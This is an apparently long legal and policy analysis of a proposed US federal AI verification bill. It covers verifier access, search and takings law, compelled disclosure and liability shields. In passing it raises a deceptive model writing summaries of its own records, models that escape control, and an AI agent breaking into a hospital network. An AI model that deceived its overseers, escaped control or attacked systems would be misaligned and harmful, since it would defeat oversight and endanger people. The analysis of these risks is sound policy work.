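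An IVO must disclose any material limit on its access, so a developer can't secretly withhold half its logs and still get a clean assessment. But disclosure doesn't get the IVO the missing logs. The bill sets no deadline in days for handing over a record, and it doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a disputed record is reasonably necessary. It does require the Under Secretary to rule on disputed redactions within 30 days of a request. The bill could have the same official rule on access disputes, preferably within a week.

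The bill gives an IVO the right to interview staff but doesn't forbid retaliation against employees for what they say, which weakens that right. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, staff may be wary of speaking openly. Federal trade secret law protects people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer, but it may not cover conversations with a private verifier or reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. Congress should add private interviews and a ban on retaliation to the bill.

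### When an inspection becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable government searches. Developers consent to access under the voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut, so those schemes should raise few problems, but compulsory access is harder to justify.

Using a private verifier does not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railroads, even tests that federal rules allowed but did not require, partly because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable. The FRONTIER Act involves the government more deeply, since it compels access, sends the IVO's report to the Under Secretary and lets the Attorney General see the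 supporting material on request. A court would probably treat an IVO's compulsory demands as government searches.

The financial audit is the best counterexample, because securities law requires listed companies to hire auditors, yet courts don't ordinarily treat an audit as a government search. But an auditor who can't see the books mainly responds by refusing to give a clean opinion. Congress could copy this by dropping the daily penalty and having the IVO treat a developer's refusal to give access as a failure to show adequate mitigation. That would reduce the constitutional risk but put less pressure on the developer, since the bill lets a company release a model after a bad assessment.

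If the demand is a search, the developer must generally have a chance to contest it. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. Owners who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. This requirement is modest, since the police could issue a subpoena without a judge's approval and a hearing would be necessary only if the hotel objected.

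The FRONTIER Act contains no procedure for contesting an IVO's request. The government would have to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before the developer paid anything. But the penalty could grow in the meantime. A developer that refused access for 90 days and then lost could owe up to $90 million. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court has objected to penalties so severe that they deter people from testing a law in court. Congress has no good reason to risk that objection, though it is debatable whether $90 million would deter companies this rich.

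### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, where police were looking for stolen car parts. Such inspections are reasonable if they meet three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
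- The statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four industries of this kind: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels because it found that nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

Frontier developers would struggle to make the same argument, given how often their own executives warn of catastrophe. They could argue instead that the industry has no long history of close regulation. The Court partly answered that point in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, when it said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never count as closely regulated. The FRONTIER Act's registration, audits and incident reports would also help make the industry closely regulated.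 A court could reasonably rule for either side.

*Burger*'s other conditions for warrantless inspections are a bigger obstacle. Skipping the warrant is harder to justify for a developer, which can preserve its logs while a judge considers an objection, than for a junkyard, which can sell a stolen part before the police return with a warrant. A right to all "reasonably necessary" information also puts few limits on the scope of an inspection.

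Congress can avoid the question by adding a short review procedure. For example, a developer could have five days to object to a request and would have to preserve the records in the meantime. A neutral official would rule within ten days, and no penalty would accrue while a good-faith objection was pending. The statute could make an exception for imminent danger. The Under Secretary could also list the records that every IVO may routinely see, so that only unusual requests led to disputes.

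Customers have privacy interests too, because a developer's logs may contain their conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company. People can therefore keep Fourth Amendment rights in some records that a company holds about them. Conversations with an AI system can be at least as revealing as location history. If an IVO copied a conversation to document a monitoring failure, the bill would let the Attorney General request it without a warrant. IVOs should use anonymized samples where they can, and the statute should bar prosecutors from using these requests to investigate customers.

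### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides and objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

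The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out how the agency would use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it had submitted on those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

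A developer would likewise know the terms of a verification statute before it handed over any records. But courts don't accept every condition. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients and let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the requirement. According to the lead opinion, permission to keep selling a lawful product was not enough of a benefit to make the companies give up their trade secrets.

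In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court took a similar view of a rule that required raisin farmers to give the government part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. Frontier models are more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than like raisins, at least when the information concerns their hazards, but a cheaper training method is closer to Philip Morris's recipes.

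*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) could matter if verifiers work in a developer's offices. The Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Appeals courts do not appear to have extended this rule from land to data. The Court also said that, even for physical access, the government may generally require health and safety inspections as a condition of a license or permit, and that searches consistent with the Fourth Amendment are not takings. The FRONTIER Act already bars large developers from operating without registering, and Congress could strengthen its position by making access an express condition of registration.

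These cases suggest the following results, leaving aside the First Amendment limits on compelled publication:

| What happens to the secret | Probably a taking? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier reads it in confidence | No | The secret keeps its value |
| The Under Secretary receives it in confidence | No | The developer knew the terms, and the secret keeps its value |
| The government publishes test results about hazards, as the statute said it would | Probably not | This resembles *Monsanto* after 1978 |
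| The government publishes a training method after promising confidentiality | Yes | This resembles *Monsanto* from 1972 to 1978 |
| A new law orders a developer to publish its training methods | Probably | Publication destroys the secret, and much of it has little to do with safety |

A taking is lawful if the government pays for it, so a developer could normally sue the federal government for compensation but not block the law. That compensation could be large, because a training method that gives a company a six-month lead might be worth billions. A legislature that wants verifiers to see such secrets should therefore protect their confidentiality.

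### Leaks, public records and classified material

A verifier that works for several developers is an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act makes it more attractive by requiring each IVO to keep its unredacted reports and the supporting material for at least five years. Yet an applicant does not have to describe its own cybersecurity in its plan, although the Under Secretary could require this by regulation. The duty to keep records may also conflict with a developer's rule that nothing leaves its premises. An archive kept at the developer's site, but sealed so that the developer could not open or alter it, would solve both problems.

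Security measures such as escorts may make employees less frank with evaluators. During the test at OpenAI, the company had the two evaluators accompanied on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This should produce franker conversations, but it relies more on the evaluators' discretion.

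Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarize material that is too sensitive to share. That might work for routine records, but it would be a poor way to investigate whether a model is deceptive if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the summary.

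Government copies create another risk, because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The bill exempts IVO reports and supporting material that reach the Under Secretary, but the exemption has gaps:

- It does not mention copies held by the Attorney General.
- It does not cover compliance audits, incident reports or the regular summaries of risk from internal models. Developers would have to rely on FOIA's general exemption for confidential business information.
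- State attorneys general may opt in to receive IVO reports, and state public-records laws would govern their copies.
- FOIA asks any newer law that creates an exemption to cite a specific paragraph of the act, and the bill cites only the section.

A court might well honor the exemption despite the missing citation, since Congress's intention is clear. But Congress could easily close all four gaps, and until it does, developers have a defensible reason to resist handing over documents.

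An IVO's right of access would not give its staff the security clearances needed to see classified information, and the bill doesn't explain how they would get them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk narrows this gap by excluding lawful federal activity, which would cover much of the military's use of AI. But testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon could involve classified facts even at a company with no military contracts. Government specialists, or a subcontractor with clearances, could run those tests and give the IVO an unclassified conclusion. The IVO would then have to disclose that it had relied on someone else's judgment.

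### Staff who move between verifiers and developers

Evaluators remember what they read, so a secure laptop can't stop them from taking a developer's ideas to a rival. AI companies worry about this, according to The Straits Times. Noncompete clauses are the usual contractual safeguard, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most of them. Nondisclosure agreements are still enforceable there, though it is difficult to prove that a former evaluator used a secret rather than having the same idea independently.

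Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move from industry to auditing or back. The FRONTIER Act has none, although the Under Secretary could add one through the conflict-of-interest rules. A short period might be enough, because AI methods quickly go out of date. Six months of paid leave for evaluators who had seen training methods would protect much of the value of the trade secrets without driving qualified people out of a small profession.

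Congress could also put the burden on the verifier. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top financial officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule could bar an IVO from assessing a developer for a year after one of the IVO's lead assessors on that developer went to work there. With only two or three IVOs, though, one resignation could leave a developer without a verifier, so the Under Secretary would need the power to grant exceptions.

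Random assignment makes confidentiality harder to protect, because it could send an IVO from one developer to a direct competitor every few years. The IVO could use a separate team for each developer and refer to unreleased models by codename. Under federal law, government employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can go to prison for up to a year, but that law does not generally cover private verifiers. Congress could extend it to IVO staff, with an exception for those who tell the Under Secretary about a danger.

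## What must be published: compelled speech and the First Amendment

Customers, investors and the public can't inspect a developer's records, so they know only what the developer or someone else publishes. A statute can make the developer publish more, but the First Amendment protects companies from some kinds of forced speech. It may also limit the government's power to stop a company from releasing a model.

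### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, developers would post four kinds of document on their websites:

| Document | Who publishes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large and very large developers | Within a year of enactment; reasons for major changes within 30 days |
| Model report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model |
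| Compliance audit: summary and redacted report | Large and very large developers | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| IVO assessment: summary and redacted report | Very large developers | Within 30 days of receiving it |

The model report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. The bill forbids developers from knowingly misleading readers of this report, but it has no such express ban for the summaries of audits and IVO assessments, which developers would presumably write themselves. A summary could emphasize an IVO's praise and leave readers to find the IVO's main objection in the full report. It would be better for the IVO to write the summary.

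Incident reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal models would go only to officials. An IVO that decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds must tell the Under Secretary and the developer, but nobody has to tell the public. The favorable report could stay on the developer's website for months, until the next regular assessment replaced it. Congress could require the developer to post a notice that the finding no longer holds, leaving out the sensitive details.

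### Who decides what to black out

A developer may redact its framework, model reports and compliance audits to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its methods of preventing risk, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The rule for IVO assessments is stricter, because it allows only redactions that are "reasonably necessary" to protect much the same interests or someone's privacy. The Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can also challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule, and may read the unredacted text before ruling. A developer that redacted too much would breach its duty to publish and could face the bill's daily penalties.

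If METR's study of Anthropic's research speed had been an IVO assessment, these rules would probably have allowed many of the company's redactions. But an official could have read the redacted evidence and overruled any redaction that went too far.

The bill has no comparable review for compliance audits. It also gives an IVO no right to challenge redactions or to tell the public that they have made its report misleading. Anthropic already lets its second tier of evaluators criticize redactions publicly, so a licensed IVO could have less freedom to speak than some evaluators have by contract.

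### How courts test a duty to publish

When a company challenges a duty to publish, the result often depends on which standard the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three standards in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what a speaker must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

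The test that is easiest for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Such a requirement passes the test if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

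Courts once applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That changed after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Many of the centers opposed abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is controversial.

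Scientific disputes can count as controversies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has rejected compulsory cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 it upheld a notice telling customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. A developer could compare a compulsory warning about its model to the cancer warnings, since experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

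### Facts and judgments in recent cases

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The judges accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but they put the company's opinions about those policies in a different category, applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting duty likely unconstitutional (opinion reproduced in part in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024). A separate duty to post terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed over it, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).

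Even a literally true statement can imply a judgment. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that some companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The rule concerned minerals that might have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the court objected that the declaration made companies suggest that their own products were morally tainted. The court also confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. A developer could use both points against a duty to post an IVO's criticism.

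The closest guide for AI is a ruling of November 9, 2026 on two California climate laws, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarizes. The Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it found that requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers likely failed strict scrutiny, as did requiring them to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Those reports would have made companies predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

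California argued that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing any policy, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. That seems right for many business risks, but the judges were not persuaded.

Like those risk reports, frontier AI frameworks involve prediction and judgment. The FRONTIER Act would make a developer publish its risk thresholds and describe how it decides whether to deploy a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require published frameworks, so an opponent could use the climate ruling against those laws. The best defense is that a framework describes procedures the company has adopted for its own products, which is closer to the existing policies in *X Corp.* than to a climate forecast.

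The climate ruling is preliminary, and Judge Bennett dissented in part. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that Bennett would have blocked even the duty to report a company's own emissions. In Bennett's view, such figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

### xAI's challenge in California

The Ninth Circuit is also considering a case about AI itself, in which the developer xAI wants to block California's AB 2013. The law requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it while the case continues. Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate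 First Amendment* (2026). The judge was inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial but still applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win.

The company appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings on climate and drug prices, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The drug-price ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), treats economic information about particular products as commercial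 speech. The court had not published a decision in xAI's case by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that the law is unworkable. But even a clear win for California would not settle whether a state can require developers to publish judgments about risk, because AB 2013 mostly requires facts about data.

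### Three sentences a developer might have to publish

These cases suggest different results for three invented sentences:

| Sentence | What a court would probably ask | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| "The model answered 61% of the questions on this biology test correctly." | Does the score help customers or investors judge the product? | Safest |
| "We followed our framework when we released this model." | Does the framework set out definite steps? | Fairly safe if it does |
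| "Our verifier finds the model's catastrophic risk unacceptable." | Must the developer spread a judgment it disputes? | Most vulnerable |

The test score is the safest disclosure to require because, like a company's own emissions, it is a past measurement of something the company controls. A second team can also repeat the test. But legislators should require only the number. Making the developer call a score of 61% "dangerous" would add a judgment that the developer and many experts might reject.

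Even the bare score may have little to do with any sale. Judge Bernal relied on buyers' need to compare models, but a company choosing a customer-service chatbot may not care whether the model could help a terrorist. The people most at risk from a catastrophe are often bystanders who don't buy the model. The link to commerce is weaker still for a model that the developer uses only internally. Congress could strengthen its case by gathering evidence that insurers, investors and business customers would use the scores. In the climate case, California lacked evidence for its claim that its law would prevent misleading speech, so the judges rejected that claim.

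Whether a developer's statement that it complied with its framework is fact or opinion depends on the framework. If the framework requires six tests before release, anyone with the records can check whether the developer ran them. If it promises only to manage risks "appropriately", a statement of compliance is mostly opinion. A statute could require the developer to list the steps it took, with dates, and leave the overall conclusion to the auditor.

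The third sentence combines a prediction about a rare event with a value judgment about whether the benefits justify the risk. The developer may sincerely disagree with both. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. A developer could likewise object to hosting a hostile report on its own website.

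The government could reply that the verifier did reach that conclusion, and that listed companies already include their auditors' opinions in their annual reports. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, while an IVO would apply a balancing test on which competent experts could differ. The government could also argue that the duty survives strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. But it would struggle to show that the duty is narrowly tailored, because there is an easier way to inform the public.

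### Letting the government publish the verdict

The First Amendment doesn't stop the government from publishing information itself. The Under Secretary could post each IVO report on a government website after the redactions, and the developer could post a reply. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court suggested that California could advertise its own services instead of making the pregnancy centers do it. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit mentioned that the state could estimate suppliers' emissions itself instead of making companies report them.

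Congress could make publication a condition of the IVO's license. Requiring the IVO to publish would burden it less than the same requirement would burden the developer, because the IVO chooses to do this work and the opinion is its own. The developer would also lose control over the summary.

A duty to write a report can raise First Amendment problems even if the report stays confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a duty to write confidential reports on how online services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could raise the same objection to the regular risk summaries that the FRONTIER Act would make it send to the Under Secretary. Verification can reduce this problem if the developer supplies records and the verifier writes the judgments.

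Congress should also specify what happens to the rest of the FRONTIER Act if a court strikes down one of its publication duties. The Act has no severability clause, which is a provision that the rest of a law should stay in force if part of it is struck down. One of the California climate laws has such a clause. Courts often keep the rest of a law without one, but adding it would make it less likely that a ruling against the published summaries would also end the assessments.

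### Whether a model is speech

If releasing a model is speech, a law that requires a license for the release or lets an official suspend it may be a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

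Developers could start with the cases on source code. Federal export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before he could post his encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that this was a prior restraint, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

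In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order was lawful because it targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. The training process sets these billions of numbers, and although researchers can study them, nobody reads them to learn what a programmer thinks.

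Developers have a better argument that a model's answers are speech, or at least that users have a right to receive them, but some judges have been cautious about this. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett questioned whether a social media platform's decisions to remove posts are still expressive if the company leaves them to an AI tool.

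The counterargument is that a law on catastrophic risk regulates what models do rather than what they say. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network may write code and messages to do it, but laws against hacking apply to people who do the same. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, even though this also stopped the sale of books. The argument is strong for agents that act on their own but weaker for models that only answer questions, because there the danger comes from the information itself.

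### When a suspension would be a prior restraint

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because it does not require a license to release a model. Large developers have to register by filing a form and paying a fee, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration because of a model's outputs. A bad assessment doesn't block a release. The main exception is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend or restrict a model by emergency order.

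An order against a model that attacks computers or escapes control would be easiest to defend as a regulation of conduct. If the Secretary instead suspended a model because it explained how to make a weapon, the developer could call the order censorship. The government would still have some support. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, although it applied a demanding test. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the ruling is a weak precedent because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The bill's exclusion for publicly available information would help the government, because an order could not rest on facts anyone can look up.

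How a model is released also affects how easily an order could be defended. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the Secretary could order it to block help with biological weapons and leave almost every other conversation alone. An order not to publish the weights would look more like stopping a publication. Narrower restrictions might not work in that case, since users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The bill lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or channels of access but does not require the narrowest effective restriction. Adding that requirement would make the orders easier to defend.

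The bill's limits on court review are harder to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt judicial decision when officials block speech because of its content. Under the bill, a provisional emergency order could last up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order. An exception preserves claims that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional, but it may not cover a claim that a particular order suppresses speech.

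The government could answer that *Freedman* doesn't apply, because the Court has not demanded the same safeguards for permits that have nothing to do with a speaker's message. But a developer might suspect that the Secretary had invoked a catastrophic risk to punish it for its model's political answers, and Congress should let the developer take that claim to a judge immediately.

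## What a verification report changes in court

If the law shields a developer with a favorable verification report from liability, people harmed by its model may lose their right to compensation. They may then want to sue the verifier, so legislators also have to decide whether to allow such lawsuits.

### A lawsuit without any statute

Suppose an IVO approves a model's safeguards in January. In March an employee of the developer finds a trick that makes the model write code for attacking computer networks. A fix would take a week, but managers postpone it until after a product launch. In May a criminal uses the same trick to shut down a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients die. The family of one patient sues the developer.

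The family doesn't need an AI law to do this. In California, for instance, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. To win a negligence case, the family has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like the patient. It will reply that a criminal did the harm, but courts can still find a duty if the crime was foreseeable.
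- **Breach.** The developer was careless. The employee's warning is the family's best evidence.
- **Causation.** The carelessness led to the death. The developer may argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model.
- **Harm.** The patient died.

The family could also claim that the model was a defective product. Sellers of defective products are sometimes liable even if they were careful. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, although the judge in the *Garcia* chatbot case let such a claim go ahead.

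Under ordinary law, the IVO's approval would help the developer but wouldn't decide the case. Companies can usually show that they followed an accepted standard, but a court can find that standard too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them.

### Five effects a statute could give the approval

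| Effect of a favorable report | What happens to the family's case |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | The judge dismisses it early, probably before the family learns of the employee's warning |
| Affirmative defense | The developer proves that the model was certified in May and wins, even if it was careless |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the family shows otherwise |
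| Evidence | The jury weighs the January approval against the March warning |
| None | The usual rules apply, so the jury will probably hear about the approval anyway |

Immunity and an affirmative defense differ mainly in timing and cost, because a developer with a defense may have to hand over documents and argue its case before it wins.

A presumption can give the developer almost no protection or nearly as much as immunity, depending on how the family can overcome it. The family already has to prove carelessness, so it loses little if the presumption disappears once the family offers evidence of carelessness. The presumption matters much more if the statute requires unusually strong proof to overcome it or limits what the family may prove. A presumption of reasonable care also helps the developer little against a product claim that doesn't depend on carelessness.

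### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 went through most of these options. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 gave an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage if the model or application was certified when the harm happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysis called this "near total immunity".

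The defense would have protected the companies that used a certified system as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, since knowing about them could make later harm look intentional.

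Its other main objection was that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, while the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself, and the legal shield would have made its certificates more valuable, though that doesn't make Fathom's arguments wrong.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Unlike the defense, the presumption did not cover other companies, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. In the hospital case, the employee's warning would probably have been enough to do so. The change took away most of the protection's value, and later versions of the bill dropped the presumption.

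A milder clause appeared in July 2026 among the amendments listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to the position of the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs. They argued to the Senate committee in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so no special defense was necessary.

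The clause makes the fact of an audit relevant but doesn't mention the result, so a developer could try to impress a jury with an audit that had found serious faults. The family's lawyers would presumably ask to see the findings, and judges should let the jury hear both that the audit took place and what it found.

The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the governor signed the bill, makes the opposite complaint to the Senate committee's, warning that companies may feel forced to buy voluntary audits for protection in court. The alliance wanted the bill to stop plaintiffs from using the absence of an audit, by itself, to prove negligence. It also pointed out that the bill doesn't explain who "identifies" a standard or how.

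The enacted law partly addresses the first complaint, since it creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards. But a lawyer could still ask a jury why the developer skipped an audit that its rivals had bought. For a frontier developer this pressure seems useful, because an audit costs little compared with the harm at stake. A small company with a low-risk product has a better complaint, especially while California has no designated IVOs. The state agency could more easily fix the uncertainty about standards by publishing a list with dates and the kinds of system each standard covers.

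Audits can also hurt the companies that buy them. If the IVO had criticized the developer's slow repairs in January, its report would be the family's best evidence. A cautious company might therefore avoid voluntary verification or ask for a narrow review. Compulsory verification largely prevents this, because the developer can't decline the assessment.

### Ohio's much stronger presumption

Ohio's HB 628 also calls its protection a rebuttable presumption, but this one is far harder to overcome. According to Maisva (2026) in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, it applies only if an IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury, the injury came from a risk the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify, and the system belongs to any market segment named in the IVO's license.

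A plaintiff could then win only by proving one of the kinds of misconduct listed in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- misleading the IVO to get verified;
- breaking a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification;
- failing to tell the IVO about new risks or other information it required;
- failing to make a correction the IVO had ordered.

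The plaintiff must also prove that the misconduct caused the injury, and must prove everything by "clear and convincing" evidence. Ordinary carelessness does not count as misconduct, so if the developer had missed the trick because its testing was sloppy, the hospital family would lose even with perfect proof. Since managers knew about the trick and delayed the repair, the family could try to show recklessness. Its case would be simpler if the managers had also hidden the trick from the IVO.

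That last rule is the best part of the bill, because it gives a developer a strong reason to keep its IVO informed after passing verification. SB 813's original defense had no such condition. But Ohio's list does more to keep the IVO accurately informed than to protect the public. A developer that told its IVO everything but made a careless mistake would not be liable to the people it harmed.

A House committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Gillian Hadfield, who helped invent regulatory markets, testified in favor. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits at first because the technology is so new, but a single lawsuit could involve many deaths.

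### Whether a shield makes the public safer

The best argument for a safe harbor is that it gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, since verification is expensive and may reveal embarrassing faults. The threat of lawsuits is also a blunt way to make AI safer. Juries judge a decision after they know how it turned out, and no company could pay for $10 trillion in losses from a pandemic. A verifier could order a repair before a fault hurt anyone.

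However, a shield helps only if verification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would prevent $20 million in expected damages. A developer that has to pay those damages will buy it. An immune developer saves $5 million by leaving it out, unless its verifier requires it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. It is most serious for dangers that appear after the assessment, like the trick in March, because the verifier may not know about them.

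A shield can also weaken the verification it is supposed to encourage. Once a certificate protects a company from large damages, the company will pay more for one that is easy to get. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure to be lenient after regulators gave their ratings legal weight. A state that offers a generous shield therefore needs stricter control over who chooses the verifier, but Ohio's bill and the early version of SB 813 both left that choice to the developer.

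Even a perfect verifier would approve some models that later cause harm, since it only has to find the risk acceptable. Full immunity leaves the loss from that harm with the patients' families, who had no say in the arrangement.

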